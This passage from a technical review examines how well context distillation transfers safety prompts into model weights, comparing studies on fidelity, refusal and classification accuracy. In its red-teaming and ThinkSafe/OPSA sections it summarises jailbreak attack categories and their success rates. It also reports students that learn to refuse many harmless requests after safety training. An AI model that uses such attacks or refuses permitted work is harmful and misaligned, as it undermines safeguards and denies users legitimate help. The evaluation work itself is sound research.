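Still, Askell and colleagues warn that these measures vary a lot and don't change smoothly with model size. The inputs were also unequal, because only the prompted and distilled models were asked for a non-toxic completion. A small model might handle that unusual request badly however it was trained. The prompted small models also got worse, so the result doesn't show that distillation itself did any damage.

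### One teacher for seven sizes

Because every student learned from the prompted 52B model, the 2021 experiments can't show how distillation itself depends on model size. Let p₅₂(·|C) be the prompted 52B model's distribution over the next token, p₅₂ the same model's distribution without the prompt, and pₙ the distribution of a student before training. The KL that training has to remove splits into two parts:

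D_KL( p₅₂(·|C) ‖ pₙ ) = D_KL( p₅₂(·|C) ‖ p₅₂ ) + E[ log( p₅₂ / pₙ ) ]

E is the average over the tokens that the prompted 52B model would write next. The first term is the effect of the prompt on the 52B model and is the same for every student. The second term comes from the difference between the 52B model and the student when neither has a prompt. It is zero for the 52B student, which starts as a copy of its teacher, and probably large for the 13-million-parameter student, which is a far weaker language model.

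A small student therefore had to learn both how the prompt changes behavior and how a much larger model predicts ordinary text. This can make the small-model problem look worse than it is, because a student that could have copied its own prompted behavior well may have been too small to learn from such a teacher. It can also make the problem look milder than it is, because the stronger teacher may have made up for something that distillation lost.

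The paper adds to the difficulty by comparing each student with the prompted model of its own size, which is the student's teacher only at 52B. Suppose the prompted 810M model and the distilled 810M student both pick the better answer 60% of the time, and the prompted 52B model picks it 85% of the time. On a chart, the student would look like a perfect copy of the prompted 810M model, but it would be 25 points below the 52B model it learned from.

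Training two more students at each size would separate the effects. One would learn from the prompted model of its own size, which would remove the gap in ability between teacher and student. The other would learn from the 52B model without the prompt, so any difference between it and the original student would come from the prompt.

The human preference results show no sign of a size effect, but they cover only the two largest models. The 13B student learned from a model four times its size and the 52B student from its own prompted version, yet each won 46% of comparisons with the prompted model of its own size. The margins of error are around 5 points, so a moderate difference between the two students could easily have gone undetected.

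### Distilled and prompted models as baselines in 2022

Two Anthropic papers from 2022 used these models as a starting point for stronger safety training. Both describe prompting and distillation as nearly equivalent and cite the 2021 paper for that claim, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained distilled models further. The first model they gave to crowdworkers was a distilled 52B model. The crowdworkers supplied 44,000 comparisons of its answers for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The researchers used comparisons like these to train preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. They then trained the distilled models to write answers that score highly, a method called reinforcement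 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The paper reports that small models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'" on standard tests, while the 13B and 52B models improved or held steady. This result resembles the small-model claim but describes models after RLHF. The researchers compare them with raw language models, so any loss from the earlier distillation is mixed with the effect of RLHF. They also note that nearly all their feedback concerned answers from 52B models, a setup that may have suited the large models better. The small models were again learning from material made with a much larger model.

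Bai and colleagues also found that contractors' ratings differed less between distilled models of different sizes than the 2021 ratings had between prompted models. They attribute this mainly to a change in sampling settings and mention changes among the crowdworkers as another possibility. If they distilled their models as in 2021, using the same 52B teacher for every size, that could also have narrowed the differences, since learning from a much stronger model might help the smallest students most.

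The other paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), tested safety under attack. In it, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they were attacking. At each turn they saw two answers and continued with the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. A preference model also scored how harmless the answers were.

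By both measures, models prompted with the fourteen conversations were not significantly harder to attack than plain models given a single example conversation. Neither kind became safer with size. At 52B, the plain model scored as slightly less harmful than the prompted one on the preference model. Ganguli and colleagues call these findings inconsistent with the 2021 results and suggest that fixed sentence beginnings are a less demanding test than a person who keeps trying to draw out harmful answers.

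Different baselines may also explain part of the conflict. In the 2021 toxicity test, the base models had no example conversation and no request for non-toxic text. In 2022, the plain model already had one conversation, so the comparison measured only the effect of adding thirteen more. This setup is closer to the 2021 preference test, where the full prompt was also only slightly better than one conversation.

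The 52B comparison probably had enough data to detect a large effect. The plain model faced 1,414 attacks and the prompted one 17,739. With about 35% of attacks successful overall, the margin of error for the difference in success rates would be around 2.6 points if the attacks were independent. The actual margin is wider because about 50 workers made 80% of the attacks. Judgments of success were also inconsistent, with a kappa of only 0.32 between the attackers and three reviewers.

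The "prompted" models in this test may not have had the prompt in their context, however. Ganguli and colleagues use the name for models with the fourteen conversations, but add that they also trained distilled versions to save space and time. They say they trained their preference models on the attacks on the prompted 52B model. Bai and colleagues describe what seems to be the same data, or part of it, but say it came only from the distilled 52B model. The numbers don't match exactly, since 42,000 comparisons at about four per conversation make roughly 10,500 conversations. But the 2022 red-teaming paper also describes RLHF as starting from a prompted model, while Bai and colleagues say it started from a distilled one. The "prompted" 52B model was therefore probably a distilled student in many or all of the attacks.

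What the result implies about fidelity depends on which model was attacked. If the model had the prompt, the fourteen conversations gave little protection against determined attackers, so even perfect distillation would have had little protection to transfer. If the model was a distilled student, the prompt may have given some protection that distillation failed to transfer. Telling these explanations apart would require separate attack results for the prompted and distilled versions, but the paper reports only one set for both.

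## Student against teacher on one safety task, with and without the prompt

Two 2026 studies, by Ye and colleagues in February and Wang and colleagues in June, made the comparison missing from the early experiments. Each tested a base model, its prompted teacher and its unprompted student on the same questions, with all three starting from the same weights. Every student did better than its teacher in the February study, but every student did worse in the June study.

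In both studies, the model classifies statements as harmful or not. This measures how well it judges content, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A model could label every slur correctly and still write one when asked, so a student could match its teacher perfectly on this task without having copied the teacher's refusals.

### The task and its prompts

The statements come from three public collections, TweetEval, HateCheck and ETHOS. The model decides whether each TweetEval statement is offensive and whether each HateCheck or ETHOS statement is hate speech. It answers yes or no inside a pair of tags and explains its verdict. Ye and colleagues held out 500 statements for testing. Wang and colleagues used the same data and splits but report 498 test statements.

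Both studies measure accuracy, which counts a missed slur and a wrongly flagged joke as equal errors. Neither reports the two kinds of error separately, so the scores don't show whether a student became stricter or more lenient than its teacher.

The prompts come from MetaSPO, an automatic method for raising scores on labeled examples. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (Choi, Baek and Hwang, 2025) introduced the method. The prompts are therefore not safety policies in the usual sense. A second model, GPT-4o mini, analyzes the wrong answers that a prompt produces, identifies what the prompt lacks and writes new candidates. The method keeps the one that scores best. For the safety domain, the examples covered offensive tweets, hate speech, false claims and sarcasm.

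The prompt for the Llama models reflects this mixture. Its five guidelines cover factual accuracy, the difference between opinion and fact, emotional tone, balance and answer format. It mentions hate speech once, as an example of emotionally charged language, and never defines it. A model can therefore do better with this prompt without learning any rule about what counts as harmful. Choi and colleagues used TweetEval and HateCheck, among other datasets, to optimize prompts, so the teacher's advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

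### Opposite results

The table gives accuracy in percent. For Ye and colleagues, it lists the on-policy students. Their off-policy students also outscored their teachers, by 1.9 to 13.8 points.

| Study and model | Base | Teacher | Student | Student minus teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye: Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 | +4.3 | 193% |
| Ye: Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 | +13.6 | 135% |
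| Ye: Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 | +5.4 | 250% |
| Wang: Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | −2.2 | 35% |
| Wang: Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | −0.3 | 98% |
| Wang: Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | −2.4 | 73% |
| Wang: Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.5 | −1.4 | not meaningful |

The share of the gap closed depends on how much the prompt helped the base model, so similar differences between student and teacher can give very different shares. In the second study, the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B students are almost equally far below their teachers, but their shares are 35% and 73%. The Qwen3-8B student fell below its base model, but by only four questions.

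Most of these differences are small compared with the sampling error. With 498 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Neither study reports how often teacher and student disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points, and a gap has to exceed 2.8 points to be statistically significant. None of the four gaps in the second study is that large. All four have the same sign, but this would happen by chance one time in eight even if the results were independent, and they aren't, because the models were tested on the same questions.

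By the same standard, all three leads in the first study look significant, but the standard error reflects only the variation due to the choice of test questions. Training the same student again with a different random seed could also change its score. Wang and colleagues used a single seed, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs for this task.

### Why the two studies disagree

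For each of the three models that both studies tested, the second study found a higher score for the teacher and a lower one for the student. With Llama-3.1-8B, the student scored 4.3 points above the teacher in the first study and 2.2 points below it in the second. Of that 6.5-point change, 2.2 points come from the teacher's higher score and 4.3 from the student's lower one. The proportions are similar for the other two models, so about a third of the disagreement comes from the teachers, which neither group had trained.

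#### The untrained models

The difference between the teachers' scores is surprising because Wang and colleagues took the Llama prompts directly from Ye and colleagues. With the same weights and prompt and nearly the same questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.5% in one study and 74.1% in the other. That difference is larger than any gap between teacher and student in the second study. Decoding settings might explain some of it, since Wang and colleagues always took the most likely token and Ye and colleagues don't give their settings.

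The base scores differ even more. Llama-3.2-3B without the prompt scored 30.7% in the first study and 60.8% in the second. Guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%, so 30.7% suggests the model often failed to give a verdict the scoring program could read. Wang and colleagues emptied the system-prompt slot but kept the markers around it. Ye and colleagues don't describe their unprompted setup, and default text in that slot could have changed the model's answers.

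If unreadable answers caused the low base score, much of the 39-point gain from the prompt in the first study came from better formatting, and some of the student's further gain could have too. The instructions in the question place the verdict at the end, whereas those in the Llama prompt place it before the explanation. A prompted teacher receives both sets of instructions, while the student receives only the question and could learn one consistent layout. Counting the unreadable answers in each condition would show how much formatting contributed to each gain.

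#### The students

Ye and colleagues trained for 50 steps and Wang and colleagues for 100. Ye and colleagues reported their three best checkpoints, which may have inflated their students' scores by up to about 3 points. They also tried more than one learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). If they chose between those by test accuracy as well, luck could have raised the scores slightly more.

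Averaging the last three checkpoints, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this bias, but it could make the method look worse if students peak early and then decline. Reporting the second study's results under both rules would show how much the choice of rule affects them.

Subtracting 3 points from the first study's leads leaves 1.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Only the lead for Llama-3.2-3B, the model whose base score was below chance, is clearly larger than the sampling error. The prompt may also matter, but only for Qwen2.5-7B, because Wang and colleagues optimized a new one for that model.

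The second study is the better guide to fidelity because it didn't use the test set to choose checkpoints. Its students came within about two and a half points of their teachers' accuracy. The first study shows that a student can perform much better than its teacher, at least when the base model starts out very badly.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Ye and colleagues saw students outperform their prompted teachers on mathematics and games too. They point out that the student trains on material the original model never saw, which gives it an additional learning signal. On the safety task, though, this material has no correct labels, so the student learns only from the teacher's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

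A student can still outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the teacher recognizes 80 of 100 similar insults and misses the other 20 because of quirks in their wording. A student that learns the general pattern but not these exceptions would recognize all 100. It would be more accurate than its teacher while agreeing with it on only 80% of the insults.

This works only if the teacher is usually right and its errors are hard to learn. If the teacher always missed insults in dialect, the student would probably learn to miss them too. Copying the teacher more closely can also raise accuracy when the teacher is much better than the student. Stanton and colleagues found that when image classifiers learned from a large group of networks voting together, the students that matched the group better were also more accurate.

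The student's improvement might not come from the content of the prompt at all. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B. They normally gave the teacher the correct solution to each problem. When they gave it solutions to other problems, or wrong solutions, on-policy distillation still improved the student substantially. They then tried three short instructions that said nothing about any particular problem:

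| What the teacher had in its context | Student's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction to answer quickly | 17.5 points |
| Instruction to commit to one approach | 16.9 points |
| Correct solution to the problem | 10.6 points |
| Instruction to question every step | 1.7 points |

The two most effective instructions also made the teacher much more certain about its next token. Hao and colleagues suggest that the student gains by learning this certainty, although comparing four contexts can't establish the cause. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) similarly argues that the teacher's extra context doesn't have to be known to be correct.

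Long mathematical solutions leave more room for wasted reasoning than a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation, so the effect may be smaller on the safety task. A developer can check by training a control student the same way, but from a teacher whose prompt covers only the answer format. If the control improves as much as the real student, the guidelines on judging content contributed little to the improvement.

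#### What accuracy implies about agreement

When a student scores higher than its teacher, the gap limits how faithfully it can have reproduced the teacher's answers. In the first study, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 13.6 percentage points higher than its teacher, so the two differed on at least 68 of the 500 questions and agreed on at most 86.4%.

A student and teacher can have nearly equal scores and still disagree on many statements. In the second study, the Llama-3.2-3B teacher was right 74.1% of the time and its student 73.8%. They would agree on 99.7% of the statements if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, but on only 48% if they never made the same mistake. The student closed 98% of the gap in either case. Actual agreement is probably much nearer 99.7% than 48%, since the student and teacher started from the same weights, but the two accuracies alone aren't enough to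 confirm that.

### Putting the prompt back

Wang and colleagues also tested each student with its original prompt restored. On the safety task, the students then got wrong 4.8% to 7.5% of the questions that they got right without the prompt, a measure the paper calls "harm".

Harm counts only the answers that got worse. Wang and colleagues also report how many questions each student got right both with and without the prompt. Subtracting that figure from each accuracy gives the changes in both directions, as a percentage of all questions:

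| Model | Student | Prompt restored | Right became wrong | Wrong became right | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 74.2 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Restoring the prompt changed whether the student was right on 8% to 11% of the questions, but most of these changes canceled out. For three models, accuracy fell by about a point or less, which is within sampling error. Only Llama-3.2-3B's improvement is too large to attribute to sampling error. A change that large would occur only about 1% of the time if restoring the prompt made no difference on average. The same model lost 9.5 points on medical questions when its medical prompt was restored, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

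The harm figures also lack a baseline. Adding the prompt to the untrained model probably overturned some of its correct answers too, but Wang and colleagues don't report a harm rate for that case. Without it, we can't tell whether distillation made the models more or less sensitive to the prompt.

For a developer who plans to keep the prompt, it is more informative to compare the students with the original models when both are prompted. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% with the prompt before distillation and 74.2% with it afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 75.7% to 72.2% and Qwen3-8B from 79.9% to 78.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.1% to 77.5%. Three of the four prompted models were therefore more accurate classifiers before distillation, although the difference for Qwen3-8B is too small to be reliable.

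#### Three regimes and a remedy

Wang and colleagues sort their 14 combinations of model and task into three groups:

- **Regime A:** The prompt disrupts a student that does well without it, so accuracy drops and harm is high.
- **Regime B:** The prompt still improves the student's accuracy.
- **Regime C:** Accuracy is about the same with and without the prompt, and harm is low.

On the safety task, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fit Regime A, and those for Llama-3.2-3B fit Regime B. The paper puts Qwen3-8B in Regime C. The boundaries between regimes are loose, though. Qwen3-8B has a higher harm rate than Llama-3.2-3B, and the paper elsewhere calls Qwen3-8B's 5.5% rate "non-trivial".

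To keep the student stable when the prompt returns, Wang and colleagues add a second term to the training objective, which they call No-Context Anchoring:

L = L_distill + β · D_KL( p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|C, x) )

L_distill is the usual on-policy objective. The new term compares the student's outputs with and without the prompt C on the text the student wrote for L_distill. This term treats the unprompted output as fixed, so only the prompted output moves. The weight β was 0.5 on the safety task. The method needs one extra forward pass over the text at each training step.

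The more obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this on medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy with the prompt fell sharply to about 66% early in training before recovering. They argue that the student's outputs with and without the prompt can each be fairly close to the teacher's but far from each other.

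On the safety task, anchoring reduced harm for all four models, to between 2.0% and 4.2%. Accuracy without the prompt rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is too little to be sure of. But Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with the prompt fell from 77.5% to 74.4%, because anchoring ties the prompted output to the unprompted one even when the prompt would help. Wang and colleagues say the only notable trade-off on their medical and safety tasks was a loss of 2.0 points on medical questions with Qwen2.5-7B, but their table shows Llama-3.2-3B's larger loss.

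A student can answer consistently with and without the policy prompt and still be unfaithful to the teacher. The anchoring term keeps the student's answers similar in the two conditions, so if the student has learned to misjudge some kind of statement, it will tend to make the same mistake when the policy is back in the prompt. A developer who wants to use the prompt to correct the student's mistakes might prefer a student that still responds to it.

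### When the prompt helps again

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava and colleagues viewed restoring the prompt more favorably. They distilled worked examples for six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and averaged the results over three training runs. The students came within 1.4 points of their prompted teachers on all six benchmarks without the examples, and often beat them when the examples were put back in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the re-prompted student scored 81.0%, while Meta's published score for the original model with the same examples was 79.6%.

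These gains are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. On ASDiv, another set of math problems, re-prompting added 0.7 points, while the examples had improved the original model by only 0.2.

Bhargava and colleagues also distilled instructions and news. On instructions such as reversing the words of the user's message, students came within 8% of their teachers on held-out questions, and adding the instruction back to the prompt often brought sizable gains. For news, they distilled two reports about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder and asked the model 20 questions. It answered 5% correctly without the reports, 80% with both in its prompt and 77.5% after distillation. Distillation fell further behind prompting when only one report was used, scoring 55% against 65% for one report and 57.5% against 70% for the other.

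Part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues comes from the choice of comparison. They compare the re-prompted student with the same student without the prompt, while Bhargava and colleagues compare it with the original prompted model. By the second comparison, the re-prompted student beats the original prompted model in four of the 14 combinations in *When Context Returns*. Bhargava and colleagues report gains on three of their six benchmarks. The two sets of results are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest, especially since two of the four wins involve students that learned from a larger teacher.

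The measures also differ. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava and colleagues) reports overall scores, which can rise while many individual answers get worse. On the safety task, the re-prompted Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.7 points overall but lost 4.8% of its correct answers. The gains reported in *Prompt Baking* could hide similar losses.

The remaining difference may come from training or from the kind of prompt. Bhargava and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, on text the teacher wrote, often for only a few minutes. Wang and colleagues changed all the weights and trained on the student's text for 100 steps. Averaged over the 12 combinations with that schedule, their students did worse with the prompt than without it only towards the end of training. A smaller or shorter update might preserve more of the model's response to the prompt. Repeating worked examples may also be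 safer than repeating instructions, since examples show a method the model can reuse. Researchers would have to distill the same prompt into the same model by both methods, and test the re-prompted student throughout training, to separate these explanations.

Restoring the prompt can make a distilled student less faithful to its teacher, even when the prompt helps. *Prompt Baking* describes re-prompting as making the prompt stronger than it was originally. It also reports that distilled students kept to an assigned persona throughout long conversations, while the prompted model gradually drifted away from it. A student with a distilled safety policy might likewise keep following it after its teacher has begun to drift, and a test with single questions would miss the difference. If restoring the policy strengthened its effect further, the student might refuse more harmful requests than the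 teacher, but also more harmless ones. Neither *Prompt Baking* nor *When Context Returns* measured refusals, so a developer would have to test the re-prompted student on both kinds of request.

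## How the training method widens or narrows the gap

Two developers can distill the same policy prompt and get students that behave quite differently, because each has to decide where the training text comes from, whether to filter it, what context the teacher is given before it scores an answer, and which loss to minimize. These choices affect violations and refusals, and several also change what the student is supposed to copy.

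### Training on the teacher's answers

Off-policy training gives the student few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a teacher opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 2% of the time but goes on to refuse in half of those cases, so it violates the policy 1% of the time. The student opens with "Sure" 4% of the time. Its training text contains hardly any refusals that begin this way, so it goes on to refuse in only a tenth of those cases and violates the policy 3.6% of the time. If it recovered as often as the teacher, it would violate the policy 2% of the time, so more than half of the gap comes from what the student does after the wrong opening.

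Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is an early large-scale example of off-policy context distillation for safety. Meta put a short safety instruction, or preprompt, in front of adversarial prompts, collected the model's answers and fine-tuned the model on them without the preprompt. It left out helpful prompts because including them made the model refuse more requests that it should have answered. The preprompt could also make good answers to adversarial prompts worse, so Meta kept a new answer only if a reward model scored it higher than the model's original one.

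Both precautions make sense, but they mean the student no longer copies the prompted model. Suppose the base model violates the policy on 40% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones, and the preprompt changes these rates to 8% and 5%. A student that learned Meta's recipe perfectly would treat harmless requests as the base model does and refuse 1%. On harmful requests, it would violate the policy only when the base model's answer and the prompted model's answer both did. If the two fail independently and the reward model always chooses correctly, that happens on 0.40 × 0.08, or 3.2%, of harmful requests. The student would close 115% of the gap in violations with almost none of the teacher's over-refusal. It would be a better model than its teacher, but its results would be weak evidence of how well distillation copies a prompt.

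#### ThinkSafe

ThinkSafe (Lee et al., January 2026) follows the same pattern with reasoning models. A frozen copy of the model receives an instruction to refuse before harmful requests but not before harmless ones, and Llama Guard filters its answers.

The filter rejected only 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's prompted answers to harmful requests, and even fewer for the larger Qwen3 models. The filtered answers were therefore close to the teacher's own, at least as Llama Guard judged them. After training, the student still gave harmful answers to 40% of HarmBench requests, down from 68%. HarmBench differs from the training requests, so comparing 4.8% with 40% doesn't give an exact fidelity gap, but much of the teacher's caution probably didn't transfer.

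Part of the reason may be that Lee and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters on some of the attention weights. Fu and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe with all the weights free to change. Averaged over the five models that both groups tested, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell as follows:

| ThinkSafe version | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters | 55% | 32% | 43% |
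| All weights | 68% | 13% | 81% |

The base rates differ, so the two groups must have tested somewhat differently, and they also used different batch sizes, but the contrast is still large. Replacing ThinkSafe with on-policy training lowered the 13% by only about another 6 points, so the number of trainable weights may matter more than the source of the text.

In Fu and colleagues' ThinkSafe experiments, training all the students' weights raised their average refusal rate on the harmless requests in WildBenign from 0.3% to 17.7%. The students can't have copied these refusals from the training answers to harmless requests, because the untrained models, which rarely refused such requests, wrote those answers. They must have extended what they learned about harmful requests to harmless ones that look similar.

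#### What the filter and the instruction contribute

Lee and colleagues also replaced Llama Guard with WildGuard as the filter. They summarize safety as the average of three harmful-answer rates and the refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions, so lower is better. Across seven models, the switch moved this average by less than one point. Llama Guard judged the finished models in both cases, so the result makes it less likely that ThinkSafe did well mainly because the same classifier filtered the data and scored the test.

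The instruction to refuse matters much more. When Lee and colleagues dropped it and relied on filtering alone, Qwen3-8B's safety average rose from 19.6 before training to 21.3, which is slightly worse. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the instruction's importance, because the version without it used a stricter filter that kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model answers safely 60% of the time passes that filter with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%, compared with 77% for a request it answers safely 95% of the time. The training set therefore consisted largely of requests that the model already handled well.

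The wording of the instruction also mattered. Instructions to evaluate the request's risks and give a reasoned refusal, or to examine the request's harmful intent, produced less safe students than the plain order to refuse. This is a little discouraging for policy distillation, since a written policy also asks the model to think about the request before deciding.

ThinkSafe was never meant to produce a faithful copy of the prompted model. In the theory of Lee and colleagues, the ideal target is the set of safe answers that the *unprompted* model would give, because learning these changes the model least. They treat any further effect of the instruction as distortion. An invented example shows what this means:

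| Answer to a harmful request | Unprompted | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80% | 5% |
| Blunt refusal | 10% | 90% |
| Refusal with an offer of other help | 10% | 5% |

After filtering, the unprompted target is half blunt refusals and half refusals with an offer. The prompted target is 95% blunt refusals. The KL between the two, with the prompted target first, is 0.49 nats. Lee and colleagues prove that it can't exceed

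log(1 + V)

V is calculated from the ratio of each safe answer's probability with the instruction to its probability without it. It equals the variance of these ratios under the filtered unprompted target, divided by the square of their mean. In the example, the ratios are 9 and 0.5, so V is 0.80 and the bound is 0.59 nats. The theory treats the difference between the prompted and unprompted probabilities as a penalty, but a faithful student has to learn that difference.

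#### Copying the reasoning as well

A student can learn from both a reasoning model's reasoning and its final answer, or from the final answer alone. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in their training data but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the safety average, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5 to 44.4, which is no better than before training. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, it rose from 19.1 to 33.7. It fell slightly for Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6 to 27.0, so including the reasoning doesn't always help.

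In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, a model with the relevant safety policy in its prompt reasons about what the policy requires and then answers. A judge model that also has the policy filters the results, and the student learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer without the policy in its prompt. This stage is off-policy context distillation with a filter. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge's scores as the reward, and it can make the model safer than the prompted teacher. Comparing the finished model with a policy-prompted model would therefore measure the combined effect of both stages. To measure the distillation alone, a developer would have to test the model before reinforcement learning.

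### Training on the student's own answers

In OPSA, the on-policy method of Fu and colleagues, the frozen teacher corrects the student token by token on the student's own outputs, so developers don't need to store or filter answers.

The table gives averages over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. SafeChain, the remaining comparison, trains on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The columns for harmful answers and over-refusal show average rates over several test sets. Higher is better in the other two columns.

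| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Composite safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA scores 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on composite safety, which weights harm at 60% and over-refusal at 40%. With those weights, fewer harmful answers account for 2.8 points of the lead and fewer needless refusals for 1.2. OPSA's refusal rate was 6.4 points lower than ThinkSafe's on WildBenign but 0.6 points higher on XSTest. After training with either method, the models refused at least about ten times as many harmless requests as before.

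Jailbreak tests give a better idea of where on-policy training helps. Fu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on 159 HarmBench requests. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded, again over the five models:

| Attack | No training | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a compliant start to the model's reasoning | 36.3% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 47.2% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
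| Persuasive rewording | 16.4% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| An attacker model that revises its prompts | 42.8% | 21.8% | 22.0% |

The OPSA and ThinkSafe students differ clearly only on the forced compliant start, the attack closest to exposure bias. Their averages on the other three attacks are nearly equal. Early in training, an OPSA student still writes many compliant openings of its own, and the teacher corrects what comes next. A ThinkSafe student trains almost entirely on answers that were safe from the beginning. On-policy training therefore seems to teach the student to recover from a bad start, without making it much better at recognizing a disguised request.

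#### Other differences between the methods

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to training on the student's own text, but the two methods also differ in other ways. OPSA trains the student to match the teacher's full probabilities, while ThinkSafe trains it only on the tokens the teacher sampled. Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA has no filter. OPSA also instructs its teacher to answer harmless requests and not refuse them, whereas ThinkSafe gives its teacher no instruction for those requests. That instruction alone might explain why OPSA students refuse fewer harmless requests.

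Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit in their own comparison on Qwen3-0.6B. Their on-policy version reached a safety average of 28.9, compared with 29.65 for ThinkSafe. On the same model, Fu and colleagues report an advantage of 5.5 points in composite safety. Lee and colleagues didn't test on WildBenign, and if the results of Fu and colleagues are scored the same way, about half of that advantage disappears. OPSA then scores 12.9 and ThinkSafe 15.5, a difference of 2.7 points after rounding. The rest of the disagreement could come from the LoRA adapters, a weaker refusal instruction, a different loss or the missing instruction on harmless requests.

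Lee and colleagues also tried a variant of ThinkSafe that learns the frozen model's full probabilities on harmless requests, still using text that the frozen model wrote. Its safety average was 26.4, better than either of the others. This result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that some of the benefit usually credited to on-policy text may come from learning full probabilities.

In this comparison, on-policy distillation took 37.2 hours, ThinkSafe took about 3 hours including data generation, and the variant took about 3.5 hours. A developer could train and test ten off-policy students in the time it takes to train one on-policy student.

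### When the teacher knows which requests are harmful

Judging fidelity from Fu and colleagues' results requires comparing them with the prompted teacher's. A rough lower limit for the teacher's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench is the untrained model's rate minus the teacher flip rate.

| Model | Untrained | Teacher, at least | OPSA student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
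| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.2% | 34.0% | 25.0% |

On these figures, two of the students closed at least 102% and 116% of the gap and are somewhat safer than their teachers. The calculation doesn't work for Qwen3-1.7B because its published figures conflict, but the other two results suggest that the students learned most of what they could from the instruction about harmful requests.

Fidelity was probably worse on harmless requests. Fu and colleagues don't report how often the teacher refuses when told not to, but the rate should be close to zero. If so, the teacher would have answered nearly all of the 7% of harmless requests that the students refused.

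The more serious limitation is that the teacher relies on labels. Its instruction labels each prompt as one that "contains a harmful request" or as a "safe, benign request", which a deployed policy prompt can't do. The teacher therefore never has to decide whether the policy applies, which is the hardest part of following one.

Labels can also create a gap that no amount of training will close. Suppose the student can't distinguish between certain requests about medicine doses, 30% of which carry the label "harmful". The labeled teacher refuses 99% of those and 1% of the others. The student has to choose a single refusal rate q for all of them, and the best choice depends on the order of the KL:

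- With the teacher first, q is the ordinary average, 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 30%.
- With the student first, the best odds of refusing are a weighted geometric mean of the teacher's two odds, 99^0.3 × (1/99)^0.7, or about 0.16. That makes q about 14%.

In both cases, even a perfectly trained student answers most of the harmful requests and refuses some of the harmless ones. A teacher with an ordinary policy prompt would, like the student, have only the request to judge by. If it also couldn't tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones, it would refuse both at the same rate, and the student could match that rate exactly.

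The instruction for harmful requests is also much blunter than a real policy. A student trained on the labeled teacher's outputs would learn to refuse a whole request about drugs, including any part about the signs of an overdose, which the model should describe under Anthropic's drug rule.

Developers can keep the on-policy method and drop the labels by giving the teacher the same written policy before every request, as Wu and colleagues did. The student would then imitate a teacher that the developer could deploy. But it would also learn any over-refusal that the policy causes in the teacher, which the labels used by Fu and colleagues help to prevent.

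### Whole answers or single tokens

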